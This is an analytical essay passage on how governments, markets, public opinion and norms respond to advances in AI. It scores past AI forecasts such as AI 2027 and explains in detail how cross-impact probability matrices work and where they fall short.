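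The next step was also voluntary. On September 29 Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will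 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If Mythos also triggered this step, the companies will have hired auditors a little over two doublings after it, and nobody knows when the first audit will appear.

Both responses are meant to dampen AI's effects. The 2023 forum post that called serious American safety rules likely before 2035 was right about the direction of policy, but an accord that companies can leave doesn't settle whether the forecast was correct.

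Other government responses have gone the opposite way. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that relied on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding. Two months earlier, the State of AI Report, an annual review published by the investor Nathan Benaich, had predicted that Trump would issue such an order and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives that forecast half credit because the Court had not struck the order down. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an administration struggling to find a clear policy. In a memorandum on national security AI, for instance, the government objects to unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires rigorous testing.

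The government has even punished a company, Anthropic, for being cautious about military use of its Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but refused to drop its limits on that use. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Judge Rita Lin blocked the label within weeks and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

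The court acted quickly, but its ruling did little to keep AI out of the uses Anthropic had objected to, because OpenAI had meanwhile accepted the terms Anthropic refused. Competition weakened Anthropic's attempt at restraint. Seven months after the label, Anthropic and Trump both signed the September accord, so a forecaster who had assumed the quarrel would continue on the same course would also have been wrong.

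FutureSearch sees this dispute as a partial success for AI 2027. In the story, the Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading company in early 2026, and people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired in May 2027. The match is loose, because officials in the story threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to concentrate computing power in one company, while the real Pentagon threatened to use it to make a company remove safety limits. AI 2027 predicted how much the government would want from AI companies, but not that one of them would refuse.

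The EU has begun to retreat from its earlier response to AI. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to follow two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of those rules until December 2027. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and business groups had complained that the Act would hold Europe back. A postponement amplifies AI's effects because companies can use AI for longer without the safeguards. The State of AI Report's 2024 edition had forecast a softer start to the Act. The report gave that forecast half credit in October 2025, but the Commission's proposal a month later made it look more accurate.

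Institutions can also respond to AI under existing laws, without new legislation. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books, and thirteen months later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement makes training data more expensive, which slows AI's growth slightly, though a company of Anthropic's size can afford it. The State of AI Report had also forecast this response in 2024, predicting that AI companies would change how they collect data once such cases approached trial.

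### Markets

Markets respond without anyone having to decide on a response. High profits attract money and competitors, and high prices encourage suppliers to produce more. Investors can move money in a day, but a factory takes years to build, so market lags vary even more than government lags.

The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached a yearly rate of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, almost five times the roughly $6.4 billion that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates for a year earlier. Investors responded quickly, raising OpenAI's valuation from $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 to $500 billion that October. The new money pays for chips and data centres, which are used to build better models, which earn more revenue. This is probably the strongest amplifying response so far.

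Rival companies responded too. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead among American companies at zero to two months, instead of the three to nine in the group's AI 2027 scenario. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead at different things.

Chip supply has responded much more slowly. In his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like", Daniel Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, once the industry had built many new factories. It got worse instead, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need, as interviewer Clara Collier told him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones, according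 to *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an outside assessment of the essay. Kokotajlo was right that the industry would build more factories, but he underestimated how long they would take to ease the shortage. Until new factories open, the shortage slows AI's growth by making it more expensive.

### Public opinion

Public opinion shifts as people use AI, read about it or see it affect someone they know. These shifts change policy only if politicians think the issue affects votes, and the evidence for that depends heavily on the kind of poll.

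Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. In the autumn of 2026, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another poll found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27 percent (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

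Few people raise the subject themselves. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1 percent mentioned the advancement of computers or technology in September 2026, while 30 percent mentioned the government or poor leadership and 13 percent the cost of living. The technology figure was below half a percent in most months that spring and summer. Both kinds of poll together give politicians reason to talk about AI but little reason to risk much for it.

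Data centres are the exception, because they affect people's electricity bills and nearby land. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, including 48 percent who strongly oppose it, Jones reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project in August 2025. That autumn, data centres were a central issue in the race for governor of Virginia and in elections for Georgia's utility regulator, according to the State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*. A year later, Georgia's candidates for governor and attorney general debated their connections to data centre projects.

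Opposition to data centres slows AI's growth where opponents win, although a company can often build in the next county. The State of AI Report predicted in October 2025 that this opposition would spread widely across the country and sway some elections in 2026. It deserves credit for making a forecast about voters, which few AI forecasters attempt. But Tucson had already voted by then, so the forecast mostly extended an existing trend.

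### Norms

A norm changes when people expect to lose customers, staff or respect for doing something that used to be acceptable. Because nobody has to pass a law or rule, this can happen in weeks and reverse just as fast.

In 2026 an AI-made short film, *Thanksgiving Day*, won the public vote at the Frame Forward festival. The cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after a backlash over how it was made. Such opposition discourages film-makers from using AI, at least openly.

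AI companies also have norms about releasing their models. Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. This is a small example of the defensive response that Buterin found missing from AI 2027. The defenders' head start may be short, since the leader of the Anthropic team that tested Mythos expected competitors to have similar models within six to eighteen months. AI 2027 did predict that a leading company would keep a dangerous model to itself in January 2027, but the company in its scenario did not share the model with defenders.

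### Two models of lag

Political scientists have long studied why opinion and policy move when they do. Two of their models fit different parts of this record.

Christopher Wlezien's 1995 article "The Public as Thermostat" compares voters to a thermostat, which calls for more heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. As a formula:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of some policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they will ask for. If R is negative, they want less. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending. For example, when defence spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further.

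Suppose we measure AI regulation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public wants 60 but has 40, so R is 20. If a frightening new model raises what people want to 70, R rises to 30 although no law has changed. If Congress then passes a law that raises regulation to 65, R falls to 5 and the pressure on politicians mostly disappears, even if the law does little about the danger that frightened people.

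A forecaster who extends a rising line of public concern would miss that last step. Nobody can test it on AI yet, because American regulation has hardly changed. The 86 percent who want independent safety standards might be reacting to weak policy or to stronger AI, and a single poll can't separate the two. Asking the same question before and after a binding law took effect would help. The thermostat also works poorly when few people notice the policy, and Gallup's 1 percent suggests that few would.

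Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different model in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that policy barely changes for long periods, because a small circle of specialists runs it while everyone else attends to other things. Then an event draws wider attention, new people and institutions get involved, and policy changes sharply. One of their main cases was American nuclear power, which a few officials, utilities and members of Congress controlled until opponents turned to the courts and the states. Later work on the federal budget found the same pattern, with most yearly changes tiny, a few enormous, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain.

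In this model, an average speed of change is almost useless for forecasting. A policy that stays still for nineteen years and moves 20 points in the twentieth has moved an average of one point a year, although it didn't move at that speed in any of those years. The frozen-rate variant of the static-world error is to forecast from this kind of average.

The table puts some of the responses since 2024 in order of their lag.

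| Response | Trigger | Lag | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on early access to models, June 2026 | Mythos, April 2026 | 2 months | Dampens |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Probably Mythos, among other things | 6 months | Dampens |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, September 2025 | Authors' lawsuit, August 2024 | 13 months | Dampens slightly |
| Proposal to postpone EU rules, November 2025 | AI Act takes effect, August 2024 | 15 months | Amplifies |
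| Factories for the most advanced chips | Shortage under way by 2021 | More than 3 years | Amplifies once they open |

American federal policy looks more like Baumgartner and Jones's model than Wlezien's. The president was still removing limits on AI in December 2025 but turned towards caution within six months, after one alarming AI model. The National Security Agency, which has little to do with consumer products or jobs, gained a central role. But a sudden rise in attention does not always lead to a large change in policy. The voluntary framework and voluntary accord may be the start of such a change, or they may just be a way for the government to be seen responding.

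Opposition to data centres fits both models. It grew with the amount of construction, as Wlezien's thermostatic model would suggest, and it became powerful when it moved from planning meetings into elections for governor. Wlezien's model also suggests that opposition will fade in places that have blocked a project and grow wherever the company goes next.

### How the forecasts scored

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" is a good test of whether one person can forecast both AI and society's reaction to it. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, as a year-by-year story ending in 2026. He predicted that chatbots would become popular, that companies would train models to write notes to themselves before answering, that several models would work together in what he called "bureaucracies", and that AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026. All of these things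 happened close to when he predicted.

The story's social predictions were much less accurate than its technical ones. Kokotajlo expected AI-made propaganda and censorship to become so effective that by 2026 Americans of different political groups would live on separate internets, each with its own software. He also wrote that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but his social ones "overall not directionally correct". Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them in a podcast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander also lists propaganda among the misses, along with American limits on chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo predicted for mid-2024 but which began in late 2022.

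Kokotajlo's explanation for the miss describes a static-world error well. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and removed posts accordingly. He extended that trend, assumed the companies would have better AI for removing posts, and worked out how conservatives would react. Institutions did respond in his story, but to company policies that he had held fixed. In reality, moderation became unfashionable, some of the companies' leaders sided with Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, so conservatives had less reason to build their own internet.

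He isn't sure he was wrong about the propaganda itself. Its effect might be as large as he feared but hidden, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Collier doubted this, since people rarely change their core political beliefs and developers have found it hard to give models subtle political leanings.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* provides the only count, rating 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell from 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions seemed to do better than predictions about society, but that was the author's impression from skimming the results, and the whole evaluation took about an hour.

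Missing inventions may explain many of the failures in Wise's collection, but they can't explain Kokotajlo's, since most of the technology in the story arrived on time. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures are normal, because social effects depend on how people and technology interact and can't be predicted from the technology alone. They note that few people predicted chatbots would become companions or encourage delusions, while many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which it has not done on the scale feared.

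The grading of AI 2027 covers almost nothing about institutions, though it looks more rigorous. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with actual results and concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The predictions covered test scores, the length of tasks AI could complete, computing power, how much AI speeds up AI research, and the leading company's revenue and valuation. The project averaged across these categories because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent.

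Of these, only revenue and valuation measure how an institution responded, and both measure the response of markets. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The grading covered no laws, elections or opinion polls, partly because the chapters on 2025 contain little politics and most of the government's decisions in the story come in 2027. The 65 percent figure therefore can't support or refute the assumptions about Congress and the public questioned in the previous section.

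In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the United States would start a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 as it raced with China. One of two scorecards published in 2026 rated three of the essay's predictions as on track (the growth of AI's abilities, computing power and investment), one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

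The prediction judged wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade away. By mid-2026 the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading companies' models. This verdict depends on how one reads the essay, because the very best models have stayed private. The prediction of a government project was one of the two still open. Aschenbrenner was too optimistic in expecting revenue to reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026; the other scorecard's best estimate in March was $60 billion. There was also less evidence of the race with China he predicted than of the investment. In early 2026 the Chinese government was discouraging its own companies from importing some advanced Nvidia chips, which would be strange if it were racing to develop AI.

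For the 2025 forecasting survey, 421 people predicted that year's AI progress in advance. They did well on most of the technical tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7. The two questions about society went wrong in opposite directions:

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
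|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, whose starting figure used an old number for OpenAI. If the more optimistic forecasters had applied the threefold growth they expected to the correct starting figure, $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $19 billion, which is still far too low. These forecasters did expect society to respond, but they overestimated public concern, predicting nearly a fivefold rise when it grew by about half.

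The survey's respondents were also unusual. The organisers recruited them mostly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it. Even the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, expected revenue of only $17 billion and overestimated public concern, as she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. For December 2026 she forecast revenue of $110 billion and public concern of 2 percent, with a one in five chance that concern would exceed 7 percent.

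### Can anyone grade a political forecast?

Most of these graders had a stake in the result. Kokotajlo's group graded its own scenario, FutureSearch had helped with that scenario's timelines, and the State of AI Report's editors grade themselves. Both scorecards for *Situational Awareness* relied on Anthropic's Claude for much of the work. None of this makes the grades wrong, and several graders published their reasons so that others could object. But no independent judges have graded a large set of AI forecasts about institutions.

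The State of AI Report publishes forecasts meant to be checked within a year. *State of AI Report Predictions* (2026) gives the editors' scores for their own forecasts from 2018 to 2024, which were 67 percent on policy, 63 percent on research and 38 percent on geopolitics, counting a partly correct forecast as half. These scores are weak evidence that laws are as predictable as research or that relations between countries are less so, because there were only six forecasts about policy and four about geopolitics. Changing one miss to a hit would raise the geopolitics score by 25 points. The categories are also loose, since the editors filed their forecast about American voters and data centres under geopolitics.

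They also seem to have scored some of their predictions generously. In 2018 they predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. They counted this as correct when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model the next year, although OpenAI's stated worry was that people would misuse the model, for example to produce fake news.

Deadlines cause a different problem. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The editors marked this as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A forecaster who understands an institution well may still not know which year it will act, as Baumgartner and Jones's model would lead us to expect. A prediction that is three years early is much more useful to someone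 deciding whether to prepare than one that never comes true, but both count as misses under a one-year deadline.

Many political forecasts also claim that an event will have a particular cause or consequence. Graders can check whether candidates argued about data centres, but they can't easily check whether data centres decided an election, because people vote for many reasons at once. The editors gave that forecast half credit because they published before the November vote, and the results alone would not have shown whether it was right.

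Institutions can even drop the measure that a forecast depends on. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question was never resolved. This was itself a change in how a company governs its technology, which the survey could not score.

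Narrow forecasts avoid most of these problems. One of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2027 is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who pays when an AI agent's purchase goes wrong. Anyone will be able to check this prediction, and it concerns a real institution's response to AI. But it is much less useful for judging whether a government would act in time against something like Mythos, which is the kind of forecast the big scenarios depend on.

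## Cross-impact matrices with probabilities

Whether a government would act in time after an AI disaster depends on other uncertain events, such as an election or a rival country's decision. Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods for forecasting such events together. Experts judge whether each event would make the others more or less likely, and a calculation combines their judgements. A forecaster who uses it has to put a number on society's responses instead of leaving them out.

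The method began as a card game called Future, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in 1966 for an American aluminium company to give away. As Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*, each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes did best by investing in a different event that would raise the chances of the one they wanted.

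In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program. The program played the game a thousand times and counted how often each event happened, according to *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979), a US Navy officer's thesis on the early versions. Its crude formula could raise a 20 percent chance to 36 percent at most, however strong the influence, and an event that failed to happen had no effect on the others. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer, replaced the formula with one that multiplies odds, and Gordon's later procedure also multiplies odds.

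### The procedure

1. Analysts choose events that might happen by a certain year, usually 10 to 40 of them, by reading the literature and interviewing experts.
2. Experts estimate the initial probability of each event.
3. For each event, the experts estimate the new probability of every other event if that one happens. With n events, this takes n² − n estimates.
4. A computer converts these estimates into odds ratios.
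5. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event happens.
6. The computer updates the odds of the other events, using one set of ratios if the event happened and another if it didn't.
7. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until it has settled every event, which completes one play. After many plays, the share in which an event happened is its final probability.

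Gordon illustrates the calculation with four unnamed events. Each row of the matrix gives one event's initial probability and what it becomes if one of the others happens.

| Probability of | Initially | If event 1 happens | If event 2 happens | If event 3 happens | If event 4 happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
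| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Event 1 starts with a probability of 0.25, which is odds of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. If event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60, which is odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.33 = 4.5, so whenever event 2 happens, the computer multiplies the current odds of event 1 by 4.5.

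Multiplying odds keeps every probability below 1. Suppose other events have already raised the probability of event 1 to 0.50, which is odds of 1. If event 2 then happens, the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability rises to 4.5 / 5.5 = 0.82.

### Limits on the experts' answers

Experts can estimate each event's initial probability as if none of the other events would happen, and let the simulation add the events' effects on each other. More often, Gordon says, they already have the other events in mind. In that case, the initial probabilities restrict what they can consistently enter in the matrix.

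Take two events that might happen by 2030: parliament passes a law that requires a licence to train advanced AI (A), and AI causes a serious incident (B). The law can pass with or without an incident, so its total probability is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A|not B)

where P(A|B) is the probability of the law if the incident happens. P(A|B) is highest if the law never passes without an incident. Setting P(A|not B) to 0 gives P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B). It is lowest if the law always passes without an incident. Setting P(A|not B) to 1 gives P(A|B) = (P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B). Therefore

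(P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

and P(A|B) must also lie between 0 and 1, like any probability. (Gordon's text has a misprint where it first states the lower bound, with the inequality sign the wrong way round.)

If the law has a probability of 0.5 and the incident 0.6, then out of 100 possible futures, 50 contain the law and 60 contain the incident. At least 10 and at most 50 contain both, so P(A|B) must be between 10/60 = 0.17 and 50/60 = 0.83. An expert who says that an incident would make the law 95 percent likely has to change that figure or one of the initial probabilities. Gordon sees what experts learn from such corrections as one of the main benefits of the method.

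The test is much weaker for unlikely events. If one event has a probability of 0.20 and the other 0.15, the probability of the first given the second can be anything from 0 to 1, so any answer passes. Many of the events that most worry AI forecasters are unlikely.

### A matrix that contradicts itself

All twelve estimates in Gordon's four-event matrix are within these bounds, but they contradict each other. The probability that events 1 and 2 both happen should not depend on which one we start from, but it is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 starting from event 2 and 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 starting from event 1. If the probability of event 1 given event 2 is 0.60, the probability of event 2 given event 1 should be 0.96, not 0.50. The other five pairs are inconsistent in the same way, three of them by a larger margin. Events 3 and 4, for example, give 0.45 one way and 0.275 the other.

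This contradiction can go unnoticed in the simulation. If it contained only events 1 and 2, both would happen in 24 percent of the plays that settled event 2 first and in 12.5 percent of those that settled event 1 first. The average is about 18 percent, which matches neither of the experts' estimates. But each event's final probability would still equal its initial probability, so an analyst who checked only these individual probabilities would see nothing wrong.

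### Correlation or cause?

Such contradictions may mean that the experts were careless or were answering a different question. If the entries are conditional probabilities, an entry of 0.7 for the law given an incident means that the law passes in 70 percent of the futures that contain an incident, whether it passes before or after the incident. If the entries are causal effects, the same 0.7 means that an incident would raise the chance of a later law to 70 percent.

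Mitchell and Tydeman, whose 1978 method Schindler reviews, found that participants were often confused by the question and tended to answer as if the first event had already happened. Enzer and Alter concluded that ordinary conditional probabilities don't apply directly to causal judgements.

The difference matters most when a response dampens its own cause. In another of Gordon's examples, about the chemical industry, declining returns on conventional research raise the chance that companies do much of their research on computers from 0.25 to 0.50. Research on computers, in turn, lowers the chance of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05. These estimates make sense as causal effects, because companies adopt computers to solve a problem and the computers help. But they can't both be conditional probabilities, because if A is more likely in futures with B, then B must also be more likely in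 futures with A.

The AI pair is similar, because an incident makes a licensing law more likely and the law makes an incident less likely. Suppose parliament votes before the period when an incident could happen in 100 possible futures, and after it in another 100. Whichever event could come first has a 50 percent chance of happening. A law reduces the chance of a later incident from 70 to 30 percent, and an incident raises the chance of a later law from 30 to 70 percent.

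| | Law and incident | Law only | Incident only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Vote afterwards | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| All 200 futures | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The law passes in half of all the futures and in half of those with an incident, so its conditional probability given an incident is 0.5, the same as its initial probability. Even a coherent matrix would therefore make laws and incidents look unrelated, although both effects in this example are strong. A forecaster who used the matrix to judge whether a law would prevent incidents would make the static-world error again.

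Conditional probabilities are the right input for someone who learns that one event has happened and wants to know what else to expect. They also save work, because one half of the matrix determines the other. But they don't show the effect of making an event happen. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) gives the example of a building with a smoke alarm and a heat alarm. If one goes off, the other is more likely to go off too, but setting one off by hand doesn't affect the other. To test a policy, a forecaster needs causal effects, which means asking experts separately about the order of events and about what follows if an event doesn't happen.

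Gordon's procedure mixes conditional probabilities with causal effects. It checks the entries as conditional probabilities, but then tests policies by changing an event's probability and running the simulation again. When Gordon made government intervention in innovation certain in the chemical example, the probability of declining research returns rose from 0.20 to 0.29, although the experts had estimated 0.40 if the government intervened. The random order of events probably explains the gap. In about half the plays, the program settles the research returns before it reaches the intervention, too late for the intervention to affect them, so the result is about halfway between 0.20 and 0.40. The result should have been 0.40 if the entries are conditional probabilities, but if they are causal effects, it depends on when the government intervenes, and a random order is a poor guide to that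 timing.

Mitchell and Tydeman's solution was to ask about order explicitly. They divided each pair of events into eight outcomes, like those in the first two rows of the table of futures, and calculated ordinary conditional probabilities from them. This requires up to five questions per pair, so ten events require up to 225 questions instead of 90.

### Later versions

Other researchers accepted that experts contradict themselves and tried to correct their answers. In SMIC, which Duperrin and Godet introduced in 1974, experts estimate each event's probability, its probability if another event happens, and its probability if that event doesn't. The method then searches for a consistent set of probabilities for whole scenarios that comes as close as possible to these estimates. For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix, the compromise would be a joint probability of about 0.18. Mitchell and Tydeman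 objected that many different sets of scenario probabilities can fit the estimates equally well, so SMIC's ranking of scenarios is not unique.

Julius Kane's KSIM, from 1972, replaces events with trends, such as public concern or spending on data centres, and measures each as a share of its maximum. At every time step, it raises each trend's value to a power that is below 1 if the other trends push the value up and above 1 if they push it down. With a power of 0.8, a trend at 0.5 rises to 0.57, while one at 0.95 barely moves. KSIM can show public concern rising, then falling after it has slowed construction, but it doesn't give probabilities.

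A more recent version prevents the contradiction within each pair. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, ask experts how many times as likely one event becomes if another happens. This ratio, P(A|B) / P(A), is the same in both directions, so experts need to give it only once per pair. (In Gordon's matrix, the ratio for events 1 and 2 is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 one way and 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 the other.) The ratios for the possible outcomes of B, weighted by their probabilities, must also average 1. If an incident has a probability of 0.6 and makes the law 1.4 times as likely, then having no incident must make it 0.4 times as likely, because 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.

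Because the ratio is symmetric, it can't represent an incident that makes a law more likely when that law then prevents incidents. Salo and colleagues state that it measures dependence, not causation. That is a sensible choice for the safety of nuclear waste stores, their subject, where much of the uncertainty is about geology and materials, but it suits political responses less well.

Even these ratios can conflict in a larger matrix. Roponen and Salo give the example of a made-up island choosing its power supply, where reasonable-looking estimates produce joint probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their method finds a consistent set of probabilities close to the experts' answers. They used it to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces.

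### What the matrix leaves out

An event that nobody lists can't affect the results. If analysts in early 2025 had listed a licensing law, a court ruling and an election, but not an AI model that finds thousands of software flaws, no number of simulations would have produced the American government's turn towards caution in 2026.

The matrix also covers only pairs of events. Suppose a licensing law will pass if, and only if, a serious incident occurs and parliament favours regulation. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. The law then has a probability of 0.25, and learning that either condition holds raises it to 0.5, an odds ratio of 3. When both hold, the program multiplies the odds by 3 twice and gives the law a probability of 0.75 instead of 1. Asking about every group of three events would solve this but add much more work.

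More generally, judgements about pairs of outcomes only loosely constrain the probabilities of whole scenarios. Eleven uncertain factors with three possible outcomes each form 177,147 scenarios but only 495 pairs of outcomes to ask about. Where the answers are consistent with more than one set of probabilities, Roponen and Salo's program tends to spread the probability evenly. Salo and colleagues instead calculate the highest and lowest risk that the answers allow, which is safer if the purpose is to avoid a disaster. Simulation can also miss rare scenarios. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a thousand runs.

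For forecasts of society's response, the most serious omission is time. In the basic procedure, all events share one deadline, so a law that passes next month counts the same as one that passes just before the deadline. The procedure also leaves out the response lag, which decided whether the insurer survived in the bank fraud model. The 1968 program did include an estimated delay for each influence and recorded which events had to come first. Analysts can restore some of this timing information by splitting each event into an early and a late one, but this turns ten events into twenty and raises the number of conditional estimates from 90 to 380.

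A matrix of forty events requires 1,560 conditional probabilities. At one minute each, every expert would need 26 hours to estimate them, and Gordon admits that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

People may not give the same answers twice. *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices* (Hilborn, 1974) describes a researcher who had built several simulation models of a ten-variable system and then produced two very different matrices of it on the same day. Hilborn's explanation was that if A affects B and B affects C, people sometimes enter an effect of A on C and sometimes leave it out because it is indirect. Entering it can make the calculation count the same influence twice. Hilborn was writing about matrices that record the direction or strength of influences, as KSIM's do, but the explanation probably applies to probabilities too. Hilborn recommended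 writing down the structure of a simulation model first and copying only its direct links into the matrix, but doubted whether even the most sophisticated calculations from such matrices were useful.

There is very little evidence on whether the forecasts are accurate. Gordon and Hayward tried their program on a past decision, the deployment of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles, but they made the estimates themselves and already knew what had happened. Analysts later used versions of the method to study air traffic in Paris, nuclear power in France and, at the CIA, the future of Rhodesia. Some uses of the method assume that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones, but Gordon wrote in 1994 that nobody had proved this. In 2021 Salo and colleagues were still proposing that someone compare the experts' ratios in old studies with what later happened. Until someone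 does, the method's best-supported benefit is that it makes people spell out, discuss and correct their assumptions.

### Use on AI

The method has had little influence on AI forecasting so far. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, recommends it to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They could use it before important decisions, for example to judge how competition might develop over the next few years. The review describes cross-impact analysis as a way to find correlations and distinguishes it from techniques that map causes. But a company needs a causal estimate if it wants to know whether releasing a model early would make its rivals hurry.

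*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, finds that scenarios have become more sophisticated but methods for assigning them probabilities are still limited. Experts disagree about how likely events are and also about which events belong in a scenario, and a cross-impact matrix can't settle the second disagreement.

Some of the recent work uses a closely related method, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events each event's probability depends on. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes such networks for estimating the danger from AI-assisted hacking. Analysts can fix the outcomes of some events and see how the risk changes, or vary the inputs to find which matter most. Experts have to judge only the links in the diagram. Where several arrows lead to the same event, they estimate its probability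 for each combination of those causes, so the network isn't limited to pairs. But the arrows can't form a loop. If an incident leads to a law that prevents the next incident, the forecaster has to do the extra work of entering these as three events with different dates, which includes specifying when the law passes.

AI may also take over filling in the matrix. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI models in place of a panel of experts, for energy scenarios covering 2025 to 2050. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's answers, even after 1,560 questions, and it would be easy to repeat Hilborn's observation by asking the same model to fill in the same matrix twice. Matching answers would show that the model is consistent, but they could still be wrong.

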